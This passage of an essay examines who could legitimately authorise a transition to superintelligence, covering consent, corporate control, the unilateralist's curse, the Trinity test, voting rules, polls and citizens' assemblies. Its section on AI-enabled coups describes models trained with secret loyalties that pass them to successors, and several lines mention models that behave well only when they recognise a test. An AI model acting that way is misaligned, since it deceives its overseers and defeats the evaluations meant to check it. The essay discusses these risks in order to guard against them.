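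Doctors rely on a kind of hypothetical consent in emergencies, when they treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that the patient would agree. They are allowed to do this because they cannot ask in time. Most people, however, can be asked whether they want a singularity. If a company let AI self-improvement accelerate until there was no time to ask, it would have created the emergency itself.

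### Those who cannot answer

About 2.4 billion people are under 18. Parents can consent to medical treatment for a young child, but they are supposed to act for the child's own good. They may accept a dangerous operation if the child is gravely ill, but not if the child is well. For a healthy eight-year-old in a safe country, a rushed transition is more like a dangerous operation on a well child, since she has nearly all her life to lose and could probably wait twenty years for the benefits. Parents of a child with a fatal disease could be justified in accepting the risk.

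Future people cannot take part in any decision made now. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, mentions that proxies could represent them. This would be an odd task, because the decision itself affects who will be born, and after an extinction there would be no future people to represent. Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, uses future generations to test the limits of the view that democracy is a way of adding up interests. A proxy could ask whether a decision would leave people in 2200 able to change course, without having to guess what they will want.

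Animals have interests too, and a superintelligence could end factory farming or greatly expand it. Saunders argues that only agents can have a vote, and that not every being with interests is an agent. No society has asked animals for permission, so not having it cannot be a special objection to AI. But a deciding body could have a duty to examine how its decision would affect animals. Fung and Gray treat such duties in general as a weaker form of influence than a vote.

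Even if every adult on Earth said yes, not everyone affected would have consented. The most anyone could obtain is authorisation from a body that also acts for those who cannot speak for themselves.

### Agreeing to something nobody can foresee

Informed consent requires people to understand what will happen, but a singularity is by definition a transformation beyond which they cannot foresee events. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes "transformative experiences", which people cannot fully understand in advance because the experiences radically change what they know or what they care about. A singularity could be such an experience for everyone at once. If consent requires foresight, nobody could consent to a singularity, however long they deliberated.

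The best reply is that people can knowingly accept their own ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a patient's consent is valid if she knows how little she understands and still prefers to go ahead. Volunteers in the first trial of a drug similarly agree to take it before anyone knows all its side effects. By the same reasoning, an adult could validly agree to a one-way journey to another planet. Such consent depends on people being told what is known and what is not.

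A person can consent to something unforeseeable under certain conditions, but AI companies do not currently meet them. People can give informed consent without knowing all the relevant facts if the science is at an early stage, but not if somebody is hiding those facts from them. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, and whatever its reasons, voters who had to decide today would lack information that the company already has.

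Volunteers in a drug trial can also leave at any time. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that people may be unable to give up the right not to be in a trial they cannot leave, just as they cannot give up the right not to be a slave. A runaway transformation would be such a trial. Irreversibility does not always rule out consent, since people can validly consent to an amputation. But a surgeon can describe how thousands of earlier patients fared, and the operation affects only the person who agreed to it. Nobody has lived through a singularity, and one person's choice to enter it would take everyone else along.

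People can give informed agreement much more easily to a limited step they can still reverse than to the whole transformation. Their approval afterwards would not make up for the lack of agreement beforehand, especially if the transformation had changed what they value.

### Whether to build general AI at all

Even a careful debate about safeguards can skip the question of whether to build the technology. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, who advised President Biden on domestic policy, argue that the public should decide that question first. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median human, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

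Lazar and Pascal argue that AGI is a choice rather than an inevitability, and that this choice would profoundly affect everyone. In a democracy, people should make such choices together as equals, but a few people at a few companies are making this one. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as evidence that societies can decline a technology that scientists might be able to develop.

Lazar and Pascal also warn that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". A company might ask a panel of citizens how its chatbot should answer political questions, and then follow their advice. But the company would still have chosen the question, and its investors would still have more influence than the panel over whether it trains a stronger model. Lazar and Pascal want deep public oversight of AI development and a well-funded public alternative to the companies' research.

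Their most distinctive claim is that AGI could end democracy even if it were safe and obedient. If it governed better than people do, schools, companies and ministries would be tempted to let it enforce their rules, then write them, and finally set priorities. People could still formally overrule it, but decades of experience with automation suggest that they would not do so reliably. A public that authorised AGI could therefore gradually lose the ability to withdraw its authorisation.

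Lazar and Pascal call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for companies to pursue AGI on their own, but this is not self-evident. No electorate voted on whether to invent the printing press or the internet, and democracies protect the freedom to invent things without the majority's permission. Goodin, too, accepts that private life and the internal affairs of businesses should be partly off limits to voters. Lazar and Pascal need a reason why AGI is different, and the argument from imposed risk provides one. Cloning is also a weak precedent, because there was never nearly as much money in it. Lazar and Pascal wanted the public to decide on AGI before it was built. They were writing when GPT-4 was OpenAI's most advanced model, and companies have since come much closer to building AGI.

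In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, accuses AI companies of tyranny because they are building a technology that they say could destroy humanity, and the people it endangers have not consented. In 2016, Sam Altman said OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world "elect representatives to a new governance board", but it never did.

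Torres also argues that the public would probably vote to end the whole endeavour, and cites surveys in which Americans are more worried than excited about AI. These surveys are weak evidence of how people would vote, because a person can dislike AI at work and still want it to cure cancer, or use a chatbot every day and still oppose superintelligence. But Torres's charge does not depend on the surveys, since even a popular project needs authorisation if it endangers everyone.

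Torres draws a more persuasive comparison. If a fertiliser company in Toronto announced that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America, the authorities would stop it. An AI company could reply that, unlike the fertiliser company, it has rivals who would create the same danger if it stopped. That may explain why it carries on, but it does not give the company a right to accept the risk for others. Altman and Amodei have asked governments for testing standards and rules on the pace of development, which gives elected politicians an opportunity to say no. But a government could grant all of these requests without deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence.

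## Who holds the decision now, and the danger of one actor deciding alone

No government has decided whether anyone should build superintelligence, so for now the decision belongs to whoever can act. A few companies could let an AI self-improvement loop run, and a few other actors could obstruct them.

### Who could start or stop a loop today

| Who | Could they start one? | Could they stop one? | Whom they answer to |
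|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and boards of frontier companies | Yes | Only in their own company | Whoever elects the board |
| Investors | No | Slowly, by refusing new money | Their own clients |
| US government | Yes, by funding or running a project | Yes with a new law; its existing powers are untested | American voters and courts |
| Chinese government | Yes, as far as its supply of chips allows | Yes, inside China | The Communist Party's leadership |
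| Chip suppliers | No | They can refuse new chips but not recall old ones | Shareholders, and governments that license exports |

Executives have the most direct power. They can give AI agents more compute and fewer human checks without asking anyone outside the company. A board can dismiss them, so it matters who chooses the board.

At Anthropic, the decision rests partly with a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as independent, with trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company's success. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), in early October the trust could fill four of the seven board seats. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, and a group of investors had elected one other director. But one of the trust's seats was vacant,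 and the chief executive breaks ties, so the trust's three directors could not have outvoted Amodei if the other three had voted together.

Anthropic's plan to go public would give its founders more power. Its seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trust would still choose most directors, but the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The trust would take over once enough founders had left. Its trustees elect their own successors under an agreement that is not public, and nobody in this arrangement is accountable to the public.

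Founders control other AI companies too. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders have about half the votes at its parent company. But formal power may not be enough. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Employees therefore have a kind of veto when they agree with one another, and they could also use it to stop a project.

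Public investors will have little say at Anthropic. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* reports that the company has five classes of share and is selling only one (Lichtenberg, 2026). Withholding money would not stop the company soon either, because it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. But it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute, so it will eventually need investors and customers, who are more likely to press for speed than for caution. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company tells investors that its core plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

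The US government could stop a company by passing a law. The president also has emergency and defence-production powers, but it is unclear whether they would let him halt research inside a private company. China's government needs less legal procedure to stop a Chinese company. However, its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt internal research, leaving the same gap as Western laws.

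Chip suppliers can slow the building of a developer's next data centre, but they can't shut down one that is already running. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips have no kill switch. The firms that rent out data centres could cut off a developer within hours, but they would break a contract with one of their largest customers, and some of these firms are developing frontier models themselves.

### Who has the best claim to decide for everyone?

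Developers know the most about their own models and can act fastest. But they also profit if the transformation goes ahead, and expertise alone does not entitle them to decide whether it should. Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and mentions the East India Company as a firm that came to act like a state.

An elected government has a better claim to make this decision because voters can remove it. But only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. About 17% live in China, where people cannot vote their government out.

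Amodei favors a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, adopt compatible safety rules and defend one another. They would have to reject AI-powered repression. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and others could join once they met the standards. He wants democracies to be ahead because he thinks a country with powerful AI could have the same advantage over one three years behind that modern marines would have over medieval swordsmen.

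This is a strong argument about which side should dominate, if one is going to, but a weaker one for letting that side decide for everyone. V-Dem, a Swedish institute that classifies political systems, counted only about 28% of people as living in democracies in 2024. Adding India, which V-Dem classes as an autocracy, brings the figure to roughly 46%. Amodei also wants to put countries that don't join at a disadvantage, so a poor country might join because it needed chips. That would hardly be free agreement to superintelligence.

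Only a world body could claim to speak for everyone exposed to the risk. But the UN General Assembly gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India, and many of its delegates represent governments that nobody elected. Its resolutions on such matters are also not binding. Security Council resolutions can be, but the US and China can veto them. A world body strong enough to overrule the US and China would itself be dangerous, because a single actor might try to take control of it.

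A state or a coalition is a reasonable body to forbid an AI-driven transition at home, but a poor one to authorise it for the world. A country doesn't need foreigners' permission to stop its own companies from endangering people. If it lets them go ahead, it exposes everyone else to the risk, so it needs a much broader mandate.

### The unilateralist's curse

It is dangerous for one actor to decide alone, even if everyone means well. In 1859 many people were in a position to bring wild rabbits to Australia. One of them, a landowner named Thomas Austin, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. One person could introduce the rabbits no matter how many others thought it was a bad idea.

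If several actors can each start something that affects everyone, the actor who rates it most highly decides whether it happens, and that actor is the most likely to have overestimated it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Their model gives a project a true value V, which nobody knows. Each of N actors forms an estimate, V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is harmful and each actor independently has a chance p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

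1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose five developers could each start a runaway process that is in fact unsafe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any one may proceed, the chance of a mistaken start is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If three of the five must agree, at least three have to make the same mistake independently, and the chance is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

The curse also applies when any one actor can block a decision. Suppose going ahead would be right, and each of five actors independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing. If all five must agree, there is a 41% chance that at least one will refuse and block it.

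| Rule | Chance of starting an unsafe process | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may proceed | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The best rule depends on how much worse a mistaken start is than a mistaken refusal. If the process is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, requiring four votes is better than requiring three when a mistaken start is more than nine times as bad, and requiring all five is better than requiring four when it is more than 729 times as bad. Someone who compares extinction with a few years' delay could easily judge extinction to be worse by more than that. The five could also vote again after a mistaken refusal, whereas nobody can undo a mistaken start. If they judged the matter afresh each year, a veto would block a safe process three years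 in a row only about 7% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors share their evidence, follow existing laws or hold a vote. An actor who can't consult the others should be more cautious than if it were alone. In their example, a single actor should proceed on any positive estimate, but if there are four, each should proceed only if its estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that actors who make this adjustment largely escape the problem. That is true in the model, but AI companies compete for money and fear losing to one another, which gives them reason to be less cautious.

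Who gets a vote also matters. Suppose ten companies could have learned to build superintelligence, but five gave up because they thought it too dangerous. The remaining five vote four to one in favour. If all ten had voted, the result would have been six to four against. Bostrom and colleagues mention this distortion and the argument that everyone affected should have a vote, but leave open who should vote.

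### When everyone makes the same mistake

These figures assume that the five actors err independently. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they all err together, and the chance of a mistaken start is 10% under every rule in the table.

Partly shared errors also make a group's decision much less reliable. Suppose a common flaw misleads all five developers 5% of the time, and each makes enough separate mistakes to bring its total error rate to 10%. The chance that a majority approves an unsafe process is then about 5.1%, six times as high as with independent errors. Requiring unanimous approval can't reduce that chance below 5%.

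AI developers could easily make the same mistake, because they use similar training methods, hire one another's staff and read the same research. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could fool all of them. A second opinion is therefore much more useful if it comes from people who use different methods and have no stake in the answer.

A more general objection to restraining people who act alone is that they sometimes do good. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that such unilateral action is mostly beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too conformist for other reasons. A better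 reply in the case of AI is that a society can try many experiments and keep the good ones only if it can recover from the bad ones.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas also warned in an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), that cooperation can make powerful groups even more powerful. Five AI companies that voted together might avoid a reckless start, but they might also use their agreement against everyone else.

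### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945, American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, in a test called Trinity. Three years earlier, some of them had wondered whether such a bomb might burn up the atmosphere.

*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) contains the transcript of a 1991 interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe told John Horgan about a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942. At the meeting, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release more energy. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. Emil Konopinski and others later studied it in more detail and came to the same conclusion.

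Accounts of the odds they accepted do not agree:

- In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation showed it to be slightly less. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes her words.
- Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Her wording shows that this is a slip.
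- The historian James Hershberg says three in 10 million, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*.

Probably nobody calculated any of these figures. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, checked the Los Alamos analysis and found strong arguments against a runaway reaction, but no probability and no basis for calculating one. Bethe once wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton seems never to have corrected it.

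Enrico Fermi's bets on whether the test would destroy the world are not evidence of a real estimate either. Bethe says Fermi did not believe it could happen and was trying to relieve the tension. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, was annoyed at first but later decided the talk had calmed people.

The scientists had good physical reasons to think that the atmosphere was safe, so the popular story that they knowingly gambled with the world is mostly wrong. Konopinski's group did admit a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and recommended further work.

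The way the decision was made is more worrying than the physics. If Compton really set a limit of three in a million, he set it for about 2.3 billion people, and the expected deaths at that limit were about 7,000. Buck also quotes him as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test. By then the deadline that mattered was President Truman's upcoming meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, because Truman needed to know whether the bomb worked.

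Compton had decided alone before, in 1942, when he let Fermi start the first nuclear reactor under a football stand in Chicago without asking the university's president, a lawyer. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) cites Compton's reasoning that a lawyer should not judge a question of nuclear physics. A lawyer could not have checked the physics, but Compton was also deciding whether to put a city at risk, which was not a question of physics.

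Scientists have made similar mistakes in peacetime. Physicists who assessed a particle collider at Brookhaven argued that it would not destroy the Earth, citing the Moon's survival as evidence. In the first version of their report, they said that a risk of up to about one in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent objected, but by then the report had helped the experiment get permission. Kent recommends that people agree beforehand on how much risk is acceptable, with the help of experts who have no stake in the experiment.

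The 10% risk of extinction that many experts see in AI is more than 30,000 times Compton's supposed limit. The Los Alamos scientists could also use established physics to answer their question, but AI developers have nothing comparable.

### How one group could keep the power

A group that makes the decision alone might also keep the power that comes with it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize control of a state.

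Coups have always needed many helpers. In Moscow in August 1991, plotters who had detained the Soviet president failed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter would need fewer people who might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three sources of danger:

- AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. A head of state might replace officers with military AI that obeyed any order.
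- AI systems could have secret loyalties. A company executive might train a model to serve the executive while it appeared to serve its users, and that model might pass the loyalty on when it helped build its successors.
- A small group could have exclusive access to the best AI. It could use millions of expert agents to plan, hack and design weapons before anyone else had anything similar.

Recursive self-improvement makes all three worse. If AI does the research, fewer employees see what is going on, and a lead of a few months may become a very large one.

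Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree on rules under which AI systems refuse to help with coups. Outside experts would check models for hidden loyalties, and strong security would keep insiders from tampering with them. Companies would give several independent groups access to their AI's strongest abilities and disclose how they themselves use AI. Armed forces would buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single official would command enough AI systems to stage a coup.

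Amodei has proposed related limits on governments. He would ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement, and he suggests that a court or legal review panel could have an off-switch for military ones. He would also give anyone facing government action the right to use AI as capable as the government's.

No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so these proposals rest on reasoning about future systems. Searching for secret loyalties is probably the hardest to do, because a model that can recognise a test can hide its loyalty during it. Wider access also adds risk, since each additional group that can use a dangerous ability may misuse it or have it stolen.

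Safeguards against a coup conflict with those against the unilateralist's curse. Merging five developers into one national project would leave fewer people able to make a reckless start, but the project's director would have no rivals. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise against such centralisation unless it is needed to reduce other risks. A single project could also still make mistakes. In the earlier example, one decision-maker wrongly decides to start 10% of the time, while a majority of five independent judges does so less than 1% of the time.

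A better arrangement would separate the people who build AI from those who approve dangerous steps. Several independent bodies, none of which controlled the models, would have to agree before any project took such a step, however many projects there were. Their refusal would count only as long as they could enforce it. A project director who already commanded an AI army could ignore them, so they would need their powers before anyone had such an army.

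## Ways to make the decision together

Independent bodies can refuse a dangerous step only if somebody has given them that power. There are five obvious procedures for granting it or for making the decision directly.

| Procedure | Who has a say | How long it takes | Majority | Who enforces the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National law | One country's voters, through their representatives | Months to years | Usually over half of the legislature | That country's courts and police |
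| Treaty | Governments that choose to join | Usually years | Each country's own rule for ratifying | Each government at home, and sanctions or force between governments |
| UN General Assembly vote | 193 governments | Months to years | Over half of the votes cast, or two thirds on important questions | Nobody |
| World referendum | About 5.9 billion adults | Probably years, since nobody has ever held one | Not settled | National governments, if they are willing |
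| Citizens' assembly | Usually 40 to 150 people drawn by lot | Weeks to months | The assembly's own rule | Whoever has promised to follow its advice |

### Laws and treaties

A national law is the easiest of these to enforce. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The bill would need a majority in both houses of Congress (in practice, usually 60 of the 100 senators) and the president's signature. Legislation can take years, and the European Union's AI Act took more than three from first proposal to entry into force. Steve Bannon, who also wants a slowdown, thinks Congress would take too long and prefers executive action. An executive order would be quicker, but the next president could revoke it on their first day in office.

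A treaty covers more people, but every country that joins has to ratify it. In the US, that takes two thirds of the senators voting, so senators from the 17 least populous states, where about 7% of Americans live, could block a treaty. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Some still haven't, so it is not in force 30 years later.

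Treaties can be faster than that. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect less than a year and a half after governments agreed on it in 1987. Its members can tighten the limits on those chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries, and the new limits bind even the countries that voted no. A compute cap would need a rule like this, because the cap has to fall as algorithms improve. But industry had substitutes for many of the ozone-damaging chemicals, and no country expected those chemicals to give it military superiority.

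### One vote per country or one per person

In the General Assembly, the 97 least populous members form a majority. Together they have about 285 million people, or 3.4% of humanity. If those 97 voted to allow superintelligence and the other 96 voted against it, the proposal would pass even though countries with 96% of the world's people opposed it.

Counting people gives the opposite result. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil have just over half of the world's 8.3 billion people. If only these seven supported the proposal, it would win a count of people but lose a count of countries by 186 to 7. Requiring two thirds of the countries would not remove the problem, since the 129 least populous have only about 9% of the world's people.

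Neither method counts people's own views. If India's government voted yes with the support of 51% of Indians, a count by population would also count the other 49%, more than 700 million people, as voting yes.

The EU combines the two methods. Most of its laws need the support of at least 55% of member countries that together have at least 65% of its population. Worldwide, the same rule would require 107 countries with about 5.4 billion people. Neither the 97 small countries nor the seven large ones could decide alone. India and China have 35% of the world's people, so if both refused, nearly every other country would have to agree.

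### A world referendum

A world referendum would let people vote on the question directly. It would be a much larger task than India's 2024 general election, which had 968 million eligible voters and took six weeks of voting. A world referendum would have about six times as many eligible voters, including people in countries that have never held a free election. If 60% of adults took part, just over 30% of the world's adults would be enough for a simple majority.

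Someone would also have to write the question. In Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley calls for a vote on AI but admits he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". This is a serious problem. Suppose 40% of voters never want superintelligence, 35% want it only once scientists have shown it is safe, and 25% want it as soon as possible.

- If the ballot asks whether companies may build it now, 75% vote no.
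- If the ballot asks for a permanent ban, 60% vote no.
- If voters choose one of the three options and the largest group wins, the permanent ban wins with 40%.
- If the organisers compare the options two at a time, waiting for proof of safety beats both of the others.

The last method is the best of these, because it finds an option that a majority prefers to each alternative.

AI could also influence a vote about AI. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 21% of Americans in a September 2026 poll had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue. Voters would get some of their information from products whose makers have a large stake in the result.

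### How large a majority, and what happens without one

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that a simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters equally, favours neither option and lets one changed vote break a tie. Most people want these properties in an ordinary election. In a vote on whether to go ahead with superintelligence, however, voters could later reconsider a mistaken no but not a mistaken yes, as in the earlier example of five developers. It is therefore reasonable to require more than a simple majority to go ahead.

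Requiring a larger majority also guards against a passing mood, and so does requiring two votes. Sweden's parliament, for example, must normally pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Two votes a few years apart would show whether support for superintelligence lasted, though an AI race might not leave enough time for both.

The drawback is that a minority gains power. Under a two-thirds rule, 34% of voters can deny the other 66% something they badly want. The default, meaning what happens if neither side gets enough votes, determines which minority benefits.

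| Share of voters in favour of superintelligence | Simple majority | Allowed unless two thirds forbid it | Forbidden unless two thirds allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | Yes | No |
| 60% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 70% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Today a company may train a more capable model unless a law stops it, so development continues by default if the legislature deadlocks. Medicines have the opposite default, since a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. If AI self-improvement moves faster than the decision procedure, the outcome will depend on the default because no one will have voted in time.

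When governments disagree, the default should be to forbid only the steps that nobody could stop or undo, so that ordinary AI research can continue. This ban needs to be enforced from the start, or the most reckless company will treat the deadlock as permission.

### What the polls have found

Nobody has held a binding vote on superintelligence, but pollsters have asked about it and about the pace of AI. Most of the recent polls are American. Labow's figures come from AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Pew Research Center published *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, and *Voters say go slow on AI development*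 (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition, commissioned its own survey.

| Poll | Sample in the US | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters, September 2026 | Should companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, September 2026 | Which of four options is closest to your view of what US AI companies should do? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
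| Future of Life Institute | Adults, October 2025 | Do you support an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two thirds in favour |
| Labow | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, 25% about right |
| Pew Research Center | Adults, February 2026 | The same choice, with "not sure" added | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, 16% not sure |
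| Balara | Registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

The questions in the table are paraphrases. In the AP-NORC poll, which has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% held this view in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. It is therefore fairly certain that most Americans think AI is moving too fast.

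It is much less certain what the public wants done about AI. Almost two thirds backed a pause in the 2025 survey, yet only 30% chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll, where people could also choose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Apparently, many people who accept a pause when it is the only remedy offered prefer something milder. Campaigners and AI companies could both truthfully cite Quinnipiac's poll in their favor, because 77% of respondents wanted to stop or slow down and 70% did not choose to stop.

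In a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, 83% agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI" (Hardin, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, 2026). Hardly anyone would say the opposite, so the result does not show what people would give up for that control. The survey offered pairs of opposing statements (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). Asked to choose between speed and human control with strong oversight, voters preferred control by eight to one, and 69% favoured a conditional prohibition on superintelligence (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*).

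Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that US voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered, and that the option of no regulation always lost. The support for mandatory standards is more convincing than the support for a pause because it holds when the question changes.

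None of these questions mentions recursive self-improvement. A person might accept AI that writes most of a company's code but object to AI that designs its own successor. The Bryson Gillette question is also only about companies, and somebody who distrusts companies might accept a public project with the same goal.

The polls also leave out most of humanity. Opposition extends beyond the United States. In January 2025, 60% of 2,344 British adults told YouGov they favoured a ban on developing smarter-than-human AI. But attitudes vary widely between countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

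### What would count as strong public buy-in?

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its prohibition until there was "strong public buy-in", but it doesn't specify what level of support would count. On any reasonable reading, the American public has not given that buy-in. If 58% oppose letting companies build superintelligence, at most 42% can be in favour.

A future poll showing 70% in favour would not be enough by itself, because people might be agreeing to a cure for cancer without having considered the risk of extinction. The question would have to describe an actual proposal, including who would build the system, what experts thought could go wrong and whether anyone could stop it. Support would also have to be spread across many countries and last for some time after opponents had made their case. A reasonable test would be two-thirds support worldwide, with majorities in every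 major region, in two surveys at least a year apart.

This test is demanding, but governments could carry it out. Surveys of several thousand people per region cost far less than a referendum, and researchers can interview people in places where the government would not allow a free vote. A government could still frighten people out of answering honestly, so pollsters would have to leave out countries where that was likely.

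Even strong support would not amount to authorisation, and Americans are unsure which body should give it. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well, and Balara reports little agreement on who should regulate it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, people's first choice was international scientific organisations, followed by government regulators, independent scientists and AI companies.

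### Citizens' assemblies

Unlike a poll, a citizens' assembly records what people think after they have studied a question. Organisers draw members by lot, usually adjusting the draw to match the population in age, sex and education. The members hear experts who disagree, question them, talk in small groups and vote on recommendations.

Ireland held a citizens' assembly before a binding vote on abortion. Its 99 members considered the country's near-total ban in 2017, and 64% of those voting recommended allowing abortion for any reason. The government held a referendum the following year, and 66% voted to remove the ban from the constitution. The assembly gave politicians a workable proposal on a subject that many preferred to avoid.

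Assemblies on AI have dealt with smaller questions than superintelligence:

- In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States online to discuss chatbots. Most thought that chatbots could behave like humans as long as users knew what they were talking to.
- In 2024, 60 people drawn by lot in Belgium spent three weekends discussing how the European Union should handle AI.
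- In November 2025, 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland agreed on 20 proposals, after a survey of 734 residents. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) is their final report.

The Swiss organisers asked what role people want AI to play in society. An assembly can answer a question like that with 20 sensible proposals and still not decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report*, a report recommending a citizens' assembly on AI drew partly on a one-day meeting in Edinburgh in spring 2026. That meeting was a stakeholder assembly, which is for people with a particular interest in the subject.

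The Future of Life Institute organised the Pro-Human Assembly, held in Washington on 15 September 2026, to promote human-controlled AI (Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). Several hundred people attended, and the speakers included Sanders, Bannon, a former Anthropic researcher, union leaders, clergy and actors. The range of speakers shows that worry about AI crosses party lines. But the event was not a deliberative exercise, despite its name. The organiser already had a position and chose the speakers, so the event could not show what a cross-section of the public would decide after hearing both sides.

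An assembly for the whole world is possible. In 2021 organisers used a lottery to choose 100 people from around the world, who discussed the climate crisis online for several weeks. A hundred people who mirrored today's world population would include about 18 from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI* is a campaign to make such assemblies part of international AI governance. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes several juries drawn by lot, each on one subject, such as safety or the economy, and another to resolve conflicts between them. These juries might keep up with AI better than a legislature does because each could meet again quickly.

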